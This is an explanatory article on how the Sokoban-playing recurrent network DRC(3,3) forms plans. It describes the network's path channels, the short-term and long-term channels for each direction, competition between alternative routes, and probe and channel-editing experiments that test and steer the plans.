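# How a Sokoban-playing recurrent network plans: path channels, plan extension kernels and competition between plans

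## What is the network, and why was it thought to plan?

DRC(3,3) is a small neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a procedure for looking ahead. It still solved nearly all of its test puzzles, and it solved more of the difficult ones when the experimenters made it wait a few turns before its first move. Researchers at FAR.AI trained and released their own copy in 2024. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly worked out from its weights how it forms a plan in *Interpreting learned search* (2025).

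Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behavior. They picked this network because extra computation improves its play, much as it improves the answers of large language models, and because its goals and moves can be seen on the board.

### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

A Sokoban board is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes, target squares for them, and one agent. On each turn the agent moves up, down, left or right. If a box is in the way and the square beyond it is free, the agent pushes the box one square. Most of the difficulty comes from the agent being unable to pull. To push a box left, for example, it has to stand on the box's right. A box in a corner is stuck there, because the squares the agent would have to push from are walls. Unless the corner is a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved, even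 though the agent can still move. A less obvious mistake is to leave a box where it blocks the only route for another. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as the boards grow.

In training, the network loses 0.1 points for every move. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. A four-box solution of thirty moves, the median length for the training levels, therefore scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. A hasty push that gets a box stuck forfeits the 10 points for finishing, whereas walking once around a four-move loop loses only 0.4 points (slightly more in practice, because training also discounts later rewards by 3% per move).

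The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program. Each level has four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid, with an outer ring of wall that leaves 8 by 8 squares for play. The levels are graded unfiltered, medium or hard. Unfiltered levels come straight from the generator, and the appendix of *An investigation of model-free planning* explains how the team used trained networks to select the other two sets. A level counts as medium if a smaller network, with its memory wiped at every step, failed it ten times. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%, then kept the first 3,332 new medium levels that it failed ten times. "Hard" therefore means hard for an earlier network of the same family, which is not quite the same as hard for a person. FAR.AI trained its network on 900,000 unfiltered levels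 only, so the medium and hard sets also test whether it can solve levels more difficult than most of those it trained on.

### From image to move

The network receives the board as an image with one coloured pixel per square, so each square has three numbers (red, green and blue). Nearly all the processing after that is convolution. A convolution lays a small grid of weights, the kernel, over a square and its neighbours, multiplies each number by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products to get the new number for that square. It repeats this with the same kernel at every other square. For instance, a 3 by 3 kernel with a 1 in the middle-left cell and zeros elsewhere copies the whole picture one square to the right. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a network built this way applies the same rules in the top left of the board as in the bottom right.

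Each grid of numbers output by a convolution is called a channel. An encoder, made of two convolutional layers with 4 by 4 kernels, turns the three colour channels into 32. The encoder has no nonlinearity, which makes the network easier to study. Its kernels can be combined with those applied to its output to give a single 9 by 9 kernel that maps the pixels directly to the later quantity of interest.

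Three recurrent layers follow the encoder. "Recurrent" means that they keep a state from one moment to the next. Each is a ConvLSTM, the convolutional version of a standard memory unit called the LSTM. Each layer has a hidden state *h* of 32 channels, which the other layers read, and a cell state *c* of the same size, which serves as the layer's internal memory. The layers update in the order 0, 1, 2, and one pass through all three is called a tick. Each layer takes as input the encoder's output, the hidden state of the layer beneath it and its own previous state. Layer 0 has no recurrent layer beneath it, so it uses layer 2's hidden state from the previous tick. The network runs three ticks per move, so it performs nine layer updates in sequence between receiving an image and making the next move. Its name, DRC(3,3), stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM with three layers and three ticks.

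After the last tick, the 3,200 numbers in layer 2's hidden state (32 channels of 100 squares) pass into a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, which outputs a preference among the four moves and an estimate of future reward. This final part has about 0.8 million parameters. The model card for the released networks, *Trained learned planners*, lists 1,285,125 parameters for the whole network, so the rest has fewer than half a million.

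A 3 by 3 kernel carries information only one square per update, and a route that winds around walls can easily be longer than the nine squares this covers in one step. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that feeds the average and maximum of each channel back to every square, but these values can only signal that something is present on the board, not where it is. Detailed spatial information still has to travel square by square, so more than one step of computation is useful to the network for this reason alone.

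Training was model-free, meaning that the network received images and rewards but had no simulator or description of what a move would do. The training algorithm, a standard reinforcement learning method called IMPALA, made moves more likely when they led to more reward than the network had estimated. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network for 2.003 billion moves. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 42.8% of levels in the hard set. For comparison, they trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with more than twice as many parameters but no memory between moves, which solved 97.9% and 26.2%.

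### What one layer computes

Inside each recurrent layer, four intermediate results determine the new state. These are the gates *i*, *j*, *f* and *o*, each a block of 32 channels. All four add up the same inputs, each with weights of its own:

```
A = W_e ∗ e  +  W_h1 ∗ h_below  +  W_h2 ∗ h_own  +  b
```

Here e is the encoder's output, h_below is the hidden state of the layer beneath, h_own is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, b is a constant, and ∗ is convolution. Two gates apply tanh, which maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, and the other two apply the sigmoid σ, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

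```
i = tanh(A_i)        o = tanh(A_o)
j = σ(A_j)           f = σ(A_f)

c_new = f · c_old + i · j
h_new = o · tanh(c_new)
```

The dot means square-by-square multiplication. The new content *i* can be positive or negative, and *j* sets how much of it enters the cell state *c*. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old cell state stays, and the output gate *o* then scales the result. In a textbook LSTM the output gate is a sigmoid and can only shrink what passes through it. Here it can also flip the sign, so a layer can hold a negative number in *c* and output a positive one in *h*. For example, with made-up values at one square and an old cell state of zero, *i* = −0.9, *j* = 0.95 and *o* = −0.8 give *h* ≈ 0.56. Lowering *j* alone to 0.05 reduces *h* to about 0.04.

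Four interacting gates make the weights hard to read, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for parts that they could leave out. Their test was mean-ablation. At the first tick of every step, in all three layers, they overwrote one component with its average value and measured how many levels the network still solved. With the forget gate overwritten, the solve rate fell by 2.66%. With the cell state overwritten, it fell by 21.28%. The same treatment of *i*, *j*, *o* or *h* left the network unable to solve a single level. On this basis they replaced the term f · c_old with a constant μ:

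```
h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)
```

The formula loses a fifth of the solve rate, so it is better as an aid to reading the weights than as a substitute for the network. They also found one place where the forget gate matters, in the channels that gather up the coming move. The network still carries memory from one move to the next, mostly through h_own and the kernels W_h2, which the formula keeps.

### More time, more levels solved

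Guez and colleagues proposed to judge whether a network plans by its behaviour, and they did not look inside theirs. This approach leaves open whether anything inside the network amounts to search. They objected to the many definitions of planning that require explicit deliberation with a model of the world, because these would exclude even a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. In their view, a planner should handle new situations from an enormous space of possibilities, learn from modest amounts of data, and improve when it has more time to compute.

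Part of their evidence came from comparing DRC(3,3) with other networks. After a billion training moves, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. I2A, which has forward simulation built in, reached 84% in their rerun, and ATreeC, which has a built-in search-tree structure, reached 57%. DRC(3,3) also learned much faster than the others. After 20 million moves it solved 80% of levels, while none of them solved more than 25%. However, a high score does not require planning, since a large enough set of good reflexes might be enough.

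The benefit of extra thinking time is harder to explain as reflex, because the weights and the board stay the same and only the amount of computation changes. The experimenters show the network the opening image several times, let its hidden state update each time, and discard the moves it outputs. Six thinking steps add 54 layer updates. On the 50,000 medium validation levels, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the solve rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six, and that more steps did not raise it further. The gain of 4.7 points is close to the 4.5 that Guez and colleagues had reported. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and also saw improvement with up to five thinking steps, on samples of 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels.

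The average combines gains and losses. With six thinking steps, the network solved an additional 6.87% of the levels but failed 2.23% that it had solved without them. In a further 18.98%, it solved the level either way but earned a better return with the thinking steps, usually because it took fewer moves. In 5.26%, it solved the level either way but earned a worse return with them.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed shortest solutions with A*, a classical search algorithm, and found that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. Thinking time also seemed to make the network less greedy. On levels that it solved only after thinking, it placed the first three boxes later than it otherwise would and the fourth one sooner. In one of these levels, the network without thinking time first pushed a nearby box one square to the right, and by the time it had dealt with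 a second box, a third could no longer reach its target. After six thinking steps, it began with the second box and solved the level.

However, the same paper plots success on medium and hard levels against success on unfiltered ones at many stages of training, and the ResNet and the recurrent network fall on the same curve, with the recurrent network further along it. Its advantage on hard levels is therefore not evidence that recurrence helps with those levels in particular, so the case for planning has to rest on what the extra steps do.

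### Pacing

The released network can output only the four moves, so the agent cannot stand still. On some levels it walks in a loop without touching a box, losing 0.1 points for every step. In one level described by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, it walked up and down several times before its first push. Given six thinking steps, it went directly to the first box and then played the same solution. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, compared this to a person pacing the room, as if the agent were "buying time".

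Several checks support the comparison. Most loops begin within the first five moves of a level, when a wrong push can do the most harm, and six thinking steps at the start remove about 75% of these early loops. The team also replaced loops that were about to begin with thinking steps, using one step for each move the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent's next 30 or more moves were then the same as those it would have made after the loop. In 82.39% of cases, no new loop started during the number of moves the original would have lasted.

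A later version of the paper describes retraining the network with a fifth action, standing still, which carried a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still, but the total number of steps spent looping or waiting stayed roughly constant. Probes (simple classifiers that read the planned pushes from the network's activations) showed that the plan improved faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

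Pacing may also explain how the benefit of forced thinking steps changed during training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves, then kept growing for hard levels but slowly shrank for medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that the network came to need the extra time on fewer levels and, where it still needed the time, got better at taking it without being forced to.

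It is less clear whether the loops are deliberate. The same team trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a loop. The probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for answering "yes" every time. They took this to mean that the network does not represent whether it is in a loop. If so, the agent may move back and forth without deciding to, until a plan is strong enough to direct its moves.

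## How does the network store a planned path?

The network stores its plan in particular channels of its hidden state, which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call path channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each of the simplest path channels represents one direction of movement for either the boxes or the agent. A high activation at a square in a box-right channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. In an agent-right channel, it means that the agent will move right when it reaches that square.

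The network marks the square where the move starts. It can mark a square that no box has reached yet, and the mark applies to whichever box gets there, because the network doesn't have separate channels for different boxes.

Earlier work, including that of Bush and colleagues, used probes to extract the plan from the network. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, those probes were adding up information from these channels, so researchers can read the plan directly from them.

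### Two pushes down, two pushes right

Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target. We write each square as (row, column), counting rows from the top and columns from the left. The box (B) starts at (2,3), the target (T) is at (4,5), and the agent (A) is above the box at (1,3).

```
             board           box-down         box-right
column     2  3  4  5       2  3  4  5       2  3  4  5
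row 1      .  A  .  .       .  .  .  .       .  .  .  .
row 2      .  B  .  .       .  1  .  .       .  .  .  .
row 3      .  .  .  .       .  1  .  .       .  .  .  .
row 4      .  .  .  T       .  .  .  .       .  1  1  .
```

The box leaves (2,3) and (3,3) by moving down, so those two squares are active in the down channel. It leaves (4,3) and (4,4) by moving right, so those are active in the right channel. The corner, (4,3), is active only in the right channel, even though the box arrives from above. The target is not active in either channel, since the box stays there.

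The agent's own path is longer, because it has to walk round the box before pushing it sideways. After two pushes down, the agent is at (3,3) with the box below it. It steps left to (3,2), then down to (4,2), and from there pushes right twice. In idealised agent channels, "down" would be active at (1,3), (2,3) and (3,2), "left" at (3,3), and "right" at (4,2) and (4,3). The paper's appendix describes some of the actual agent channels as covering only moves in which the agent pushes nothing, while others include pushes.

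The network stores this plan like a set of arrows painted on the floor, each showing which way to push the box from that square. The arrow at (2,3) points down, and following it moves the box to (3,3), where the arrow also points down. At (4,3) the arrow points right. A person would probably write the plan as a list (down, down, right, right) and have to keep track of how far they had got. The network doesn't need to store the order of the moves, because the box's position determines which arrow applies. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues on the same work, calls this a "state-action representation", in which each mark pairs a state (a box on this square) with an action (push it down).

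This format suits a convolutional network, which can store "a box here goes down" as one number at one square of a channel. A list would need an entry for each move, in order, and a mechanism to work out which square each entry refers to.

All four boxes on a Boxoban level share the same channels, so the arrows show where each box is meant to go but not which one the agent should push first. A single set of arrows also cannot record two visits to the same square, but the network has several sets.

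### The 96 channels

The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all by hand and sorted them as follows.

| Group | Up | Down | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Agent-movement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Combined path | – | – | – | – | 29 |
| Grid next-action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pooled next-action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
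| Entity (targets, boxes, agent) | – | – | – | – | 8 |
| No label | – | – | – | – | 21 |

They count the 20 box-movement, 10 agent-movement and 29 combined channels as path channels, for a total of 59. The other 37 are non-path channels.

A combined channel merges two or more directions, so the definition that refers to "the channel's direction" does not strictly apply to it. Some combined channels respond to any planned move. For example, L2H0 (layer 2, hidden state, channel 0, with layers and channels both counted from 0) marks box moves in all directions. Others use the sign of their values to distinguish directions. L1H4 is positive where a box will go left and negative where a box will go right.

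The next-action channels also represent moves, but only the agent's next one. A grid next-action channel marks that move at the agent's square, and a pooled next-action channel spreads it over the whole board. All eight next-action channels are in layer 2, the only layer whose hidden state feeds into the final part of the network, which selects the move. The box-movement channels are mostly in the earlier layers, with nine in layer 0, seven in layer 1 and four in layer 2.

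Entity channels activate mostly on targets, though some also respond to boxes or the agent. They are not path channels, but they can still matter. According to a note on one of them, L1H10, removing it changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

The counts are approximate, because people assigned the labels by judging what they saw, and many of the appendix notes end in a question mark. For example, L1H2 and L1H23 are in the combined group although their notes mention only box-left moves, and L0H0 has no label although its note reads "some box-left-moves?". A stricter sorter could have counted four box-left channels instead of five, and a looser one could have counted eight. The division between 59 and 37 is also uncertain, because a few of the unlabelled channels seem to contain faint traces of planned moves. However these cases are sorted, well over half of the hidden state has to do with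 where things will move.

### Shifted squares and reversed signs

Anyone who looks for the pattern from the example above in the released network will probably be confused at first, for two reasons.

Most channels are offset from the board, so a mark that belongs to one square appears on a neighbouring one. To find each channel's shift, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to approximate its activations as a weighted sum of simple maps of the board. Five maps showed the present: the agent, the floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. Twelve showed the future: where boxes and the agent would move in each of the four directions, and which move came next. They repeated the regression with the maps shifted by up to two squares either way along each axis, 25 positions in all, and kept the shift with the smallest error.

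In Taufeeque and colleagues' table, only 25 of the 96 channels line up with the board. Nearly all of the others are shifted one square up, one square left, or both. L1H5, an agent-up channel, is shifted two squares up and one left. The researchers checked the shifts by eye and judged them all correct, but their handwritten notes do not always match the table. For the box-right channel L1H13, the table lists a shift of one square up and the note lists one square left. For the box-down channel L1H14, the two are reversed.

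The sign of an activation can also be confusing. L1H17, a box-down channel, marks a planned push down with a negative number. According to the notes, at least seven of the twenty box-movement channels do this, so "high activation" in the definition must mean strong in whichever sign the channel uses. The activations are also graded, unlike the ones and zeros in the idealised example. According to the notes, planned moves are about +0.75 in L1H13 and about −0.6 in L1H11, a box-left channel.

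The example shows how badly one can go wrong by ignoring this. Take L1H17 for "down", which is in line with the board but negative, and L0H17 for "right", which is positive but one square too high. The raw numbers would look roughly like this:

```
             L1H17 (down)          L0H17 (right)
column     2    3    4    5       2    3    4    5
row 2      .    −    .    .       .    .    .    .
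row 3      .    −    .    .       .    +    +    .
row 4      .    .    .    .       .    .    .    .
```

The box goes down from (3,3) and turns right one square later. Yet at (3,3) the right channel is strongly positive and the down channel is strongly negative, which taken at face value would mean that the box turns right there instead of going down.

None of this gets in the network's own way. The kernels that read a shifted channel can have their largest weights off-centre by the same amount, and a negative weight undoes a negative sign. The connection from L1H17 to the agent-down channel L1H18 is an example. The *i* and *o* gates of L1H18 read L1H17 through positive weights, so a planned push down makes both gates negative. The layer multiplies them together on the way to its output, and the two minus signs cancel. The *j* and *f* gates cannot go below zero, so they read L1H17 through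 negative weights, which turn its negative numbers into a signal to open. L1H18 then marks the move with an ordinary positive value. (These kernels also move the mark one square up, to where the agent has to stand.)

Once the signs are corrected, a negative value means that no move is planned, and the network also uses negative values at walls and other obstacles to weaken the path that leads there. Taking the absolute value of every channel to remove the sign problem would lose this information.

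### Why each direction has several channels

The network has six down channels, although a single one can hold every planned push down on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues give at least two uses for the extra ones.

The first has to do with time. Suppose the plan is to push one box right along row 4 within the next few moves, and later to push a second box down along column 4. Both paths cross (4,4). With only one channel per direction, both the right channel and the down channel would be active at (4,4), and nothing would connect either mark with either box. When the first box got to (4,4), the marks there would indicate two different directions. Letting the stronger mark suppress the weaker one would not help, because that would delete part of the second box's path.

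The network avoids this by storing the two moves in different channels. Short-term channels hold moves up to roughly 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The push to the right goes into a short-term channel, and the later push down goes into a long-term one. Directions compete for a square only in the short-term channels, so the push to the right doesn't displace the later push down. After the first box has passed, the mark for "down" moves to a short-term channel.

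The same method works if both boxes cross the square in the same direction. The network erases a mark once the agent has made the move, so a single mark would be gone before the second box arrived. If the network stores one mark in a short-term channel and another in a long-term channel, the long-term mark remains for the second box.

Averages over many such crossings fit this account. Taufeeque and colleagues aligned cases in which a box was pushed off a square in one direction and a push in a different direction was due there later. The long-term channel for the later move was active well before the first push, and the short-term channel for it became active only after that push. The long-term activation then declined for down, left and right, but not for up. Their notes suggest that up differs because the only long-term box-up channel, L0H24, does not fade when a short-term channel takes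 up the same move, whereas L0H14, one of the long-term box-down channels, does.

The appendix marks only seven of the twenty box-movement channels as long-term (three for down, two for right, and one each for up and left), and only one of the ten agent-movement channels (L2H21, for moves to the right). Channels labelled "long-term" behave somewhat differently from one another, as L0H24 and L0H14 show, so the label describes a tendency more than a strict rule about timing.

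The second use is to extend paths faster. A mark travels only one square per layer update, so one layer alone could lengthen a path by one square per tick. When several layers have channels for the same direction, layer 1 can add a square to what layer 0 has just computed, and layer 2 can add another, all within one tick, which in principle triples the speed at which the path grows.

The evidence for the speed-up is weaker than the evidence for the separation in time. It comes from a picture of the network on a 20 by 20 board, where the marks reach 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target. According to its caption, the picture shows step 1, tick 0, which is the fourth tick after the level appears. By then a single layer could have spread the marks by only about four squares. The encoder can add a few more, because its combined 9 by 9 kernels respond to objects up to four squares away.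 However, the appendix text refers to the first four steps, which would be twelve ticks, enough for a single layer to cover the distance too. The argument from the architecture holds either way, but the picture supports it only if the caption is right.

Some channels for the same direction also differ in which moves they represent. L1H15 is strongest for pushes to the right that end on a target. L2H6 represents upward pushes about 5 to 10 steps ahead. L1H19 is, according to a tentative note, a "follower" of the other box-down channels. The six channels for "down" are thus better described as overlapping representations of the same path than as copies of one channel.

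### Two paths at once

A list of moves describes one route. To compare two routes, a planner that used lists would need two of them. The map of arrows can hold both in the same channels. In the example, the box could also reach its target by going right twice and then down twice. With both routes marked, the channels look like this:

```
             box-down          box-right
column     2  3  4  5        2  3  4  5
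row 2      .  1  .  1        .  1  1  .
row 3      .  1  .  1        .  .  .  .
row 4      .  .  .  .        .  1  1  .
```

The two routes take four pushes each, so there are eight marks in total. Only the box's starting square, (2,3), has a mark in both channels, so the stronger mark there determines which route the box takes. If "down" is stronger, the box never reaches (2,4) or (2,5), and the marks on those squares have no effect on it.

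Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths. Both had similar activations at first, but the slightly stronger one took over within the first couple of steps. They also mention rejected plans as one reason their regressions could not fully reproduce the channels. The regressions used maps of the moves that the boxes and the agent went on to make, and rejected paths do not appear on those maps.

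Two marks at one square can thus be alternative moves for the same box, as at (2,3) here, or moves for different times, as with the crossing boxes. The short-term and long-term channels partly separate these cases, since alternatives for an imminent move compete in the short-term channels while a later move stays in the long-term channels, outside that competition. It is less clear how the network would distinguish two alternatives that are both far in the future.

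A few channels may hold alternatives more persistently. The notes on four of them mention the possibility:

- L1H9, a long-term combined channel, marks future positions and "seems to have alternate paths as well". Removing it led to slightly longer solutions on some levels.
- L1H25, another combined channel, has values of about −0.4 along all possible paths leading to targets and about +0.6 on boxes. The note adds that it is "probably" involved in the first steps of the search.
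- L1H18, the agent-down channel that reads from L1H17, may store alternative moves down as well. The note puts this as a question.
- L2H23, the grid next-action channel for "left", has a similar question beside it, about its output gate and not its hidden state.

These are working notes, and only the one on L1H9 includes an experiment. Its result is at least consistent with the channel keeping other routes available, since a network without such a channel should sometimes take a longer route. The level with two equal paths is better evidence that alternatives coexist, because both routes are visible in the ordinary box-movement channels before the competition between directions removes one.

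## What shows that these channels carry the plan?

People assigned the channel labels by looking at activations, so the labels need testing. One test is whether activity in a box-right channel predicts, well in advance, where boxes will move right. Another is whether changing that activity changes the agent's behaviour in the way the label implies. The second test is needed because a network can encode information that it never uses.

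Two teams had already run both kinds of test with probes before anyone identified the path channels.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained two types of probe to make predictions about each square. The box probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square later in the level and, if so, in which direction. The agent probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and, if so, from which side. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

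The team deliberately used simple probes. Each one read only the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at a given square, with 32 weights for each answer. A classifier that small cannot solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts well, the network must have done most of the computation. The same kind of probe did far worse when it read the board directly. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the probes that read the board considerably but made little difference to those that read the cell state. So in this agent, the plan for a square is stored at that square's position in the cell state.

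Bush and colleagues then used the probes' weights to change the plan. A probe's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the 32 activations, so adding the weights to the activations raises the score:

```
new state at a square = old state at that square + w_k
```

Here w_k is the list of 32 weights for answer k, such as "down" or "never".

They tried this on handmade levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. In one type, the agent can take either of two paths to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make 200. At every step, they added "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped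 onto it or pushed the box off it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

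The random probes had random weights, scaled to make edits of about the same size. The ± figures are standard deviations over five probes. For the agent's route, they are about as large as the averages, so some random edits must have worked often and others hardly at all. The trained probes varied by no more than 2.4 points. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where random edits scored more than half as high as the trained probes, and strongest for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

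Part of the effect on the agent's route comes from the "never" edits, which close the short path. When Bush and colleagues left these edits out and added only the direction, success rates fell, much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes'. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance for box routes.

Still, the edits seem to change the whole plan. They gave a direction for only the first square of the long route, but in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest, and four steps later the probes could read a plan for the long route from it.

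The same kind of edit can also improve the agent's play. The team built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. The agent always did this without thinking steps, but solved most of the levels when given them. Adding a plan to step into the corridor, or to push the first box out of the way, let it solve levels without thinking steps. This improvement is hard to explain as damage to the network, though damage might explain a detour.

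The best layer for the edit depended on what it added. In the second layer, adding the agent's step into the corridor worked well, while adding the box push did no better than a random edit. In the third layer, adding the box push worked much better than adding the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may detect conflicts between the agent's path and the boxes' routes in the second layer or just after it.

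### Probes on the FAR.AI network

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on the network in which the FAR.AI team later found the path channels. These probes read the hidden and cell states of all three layers, 192 numbers for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and left out the first five steps of each, when the plan was still forming. The box probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

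To change a move, the researchers looked for the smallest edit that would raise the chosen direction's score to a set level, and they set the scores of the other answers to zero. Box edits produced the chosen direction 49.3% of the time, and agent edits 7.1%. The box edits seemed to work only when the new direction would not get a box stuck in an obvious way. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case success rate, trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. This rate was 82.5% for box edits and 20.7% for agent edits.

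Another of their probes shows why prediction and intervention need separate tests. It predicted which box the agent would go to next with an F1 score of 74.2%, slightly better than the agent probe. Edits based on it worked only 5.5% of the time, or 15.1% in the best case. The network's activations contain information about the next box, but changing them along this probe's weights rarely changes the agent's choice.

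Even successful edits often had only a temporary effect. The team could keep the network on one of two equally good plans by repeating an edit. When they stopped forcing a worse plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it. They suspected this happened because they had edited only the current square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

### Predicting moves from single channels

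Taufeeque and colleagues used the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the path channels predict moves. Suppose we pick two squares at random, one from which a box will move right ten steps from now and one from which it won't. The AUC is the probability that a box-right channel is more active at the first square than at the second, after correcting for channels that use negative numbers. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

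Short-term channels have a high AUC for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels have one for moves more than 10 steps ahead, up to the end of the level. The next-action channels have an AUC close to 100%, but only for the next move. This pattern is good evidence for the division by time, since there is no reason to expect a channel that only marked boxes or free floor to predict near moves better than distant ones, or the reverse.

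A channel with a high AUC can still give many false alarms, because most squares have no planned push. If one square in a hundred has a push and the AUC is 95%, on average about five of the other squares are more active than the one with the push. A high AUC therefore shows that a channel ranks squares well, but not that an exact route can be read from it.

The regressions that Taufeeque and colleagues used to find each channel's shift provide another check. The team first ran them with only the five maps of the present board, then added the twelve maps of future moves. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over each group.

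| Channel group | Present board only | Present board and future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Agent-movement and next-action | 13.3% | 50.8% |
| Combined path | 23.4% | 48.0% |
| Entity | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| No label | 15.5% | 40.2% |

Adding future moves raises the correlation most for the box-movement channels and very little for the entity channels, as the labels imply. (The paper's text wrongly puts the correlations for the present board below 20% for all channels. The box-movement average is higher, and the correlations for the entity channels are much higher.) The fit is still far from complete, since a correlation of 66.4% corresponds to about 44% of the variation in a channel's activity. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds because maps of ones and zeros cannot capture a path that grows stronger over time.

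The unlabelled channels fit the account less well. Their correlation rises by about 25 points when the future moves are added, the same as for the combined path channels. Either the unlabelled channels hold more of the plan than the labels suggest, or the regression is picking up channels that vary with the plan without carrying it.

The comparison with the present board is also a weak test. The regression predicts a channel's activity at a square from the contents of just one square, after correcting for the shift, so it cannot take account of a box two squares to the left with free floor in between. A channel that responded to that pattern would correlate with future pushes to the right even if the network had no plan. The comparison therefore shows only that the path channels do more than copy the board. The predictions 50 steps ahead are better evidence of a plan, since the surroundings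 of a square are a poor guide to what will happen there so much later.

### Erasing what the channels remember

If the path channels store a plan, the network should do badly when they cannot carry anything over from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting a channel's previous value to zero and having the network recompute it from the previous observation. The channel could still receive information from the encoder and the intact channels, but it could no longer keep a plan over several steps. This method keeps the activations closer to those that occurred in training than switching the channel off would.

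On medium levels, erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Some of that difference comes from the number of channels erased. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly selected path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the reduction from erasing the 37 other channels.

These percentages are probably relative to the intact network's solve rate. The intact network solves only 76.6% of medium levels, yet in the same paper's tests of the gates, a 100% drop means that the network solved no levels. If the percentages here are also relative, the network still solved about 32% of levels without memory in any path channel, about 45% without memory in 37 of them, and about 69% without memory in the other channels.

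The 32% is unsurprising because the network computes again at every step, and in an easy level it may be able to compute the next few pushes without retaining its last plan.

The experiment measures which channels the network needs for *remembering*, and these are mostly the path channels. The network may still need the other 37 channels, even though erasing their memory had little effect. A channel that marks targets, for example, can recover them from the next image. The entity channel L1H10 is one of these 37, and removing it made a difference on nearly every level tested.

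The erasure result does not show what the channels store, because erasing 59 channels would also hurt performance if they stored, for instance, a record of which squares the agent had already visited. The case that they store a plan depends on both this result and the predictions.

### Changing the next move

Editing the channels tests their labels more directly. On 10,000 transitions (single moves in Boxoban levels), Taufeeque and colleagues used the labels to edit the activations, trying to make the agent take a different action than it was about to. They counted a success if the agent took any alternative action they were aiming for.

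| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| 2024 box probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| 2024 agent probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because changing the next-action channels is close to changing the output. A network that worked entirely by reflex would need similar channels just before its output, and editing them would work equally well. The scores do confirm that Taufeeque and colleagues found where the network keeps its next move, which helps trace how a plan turns into action.

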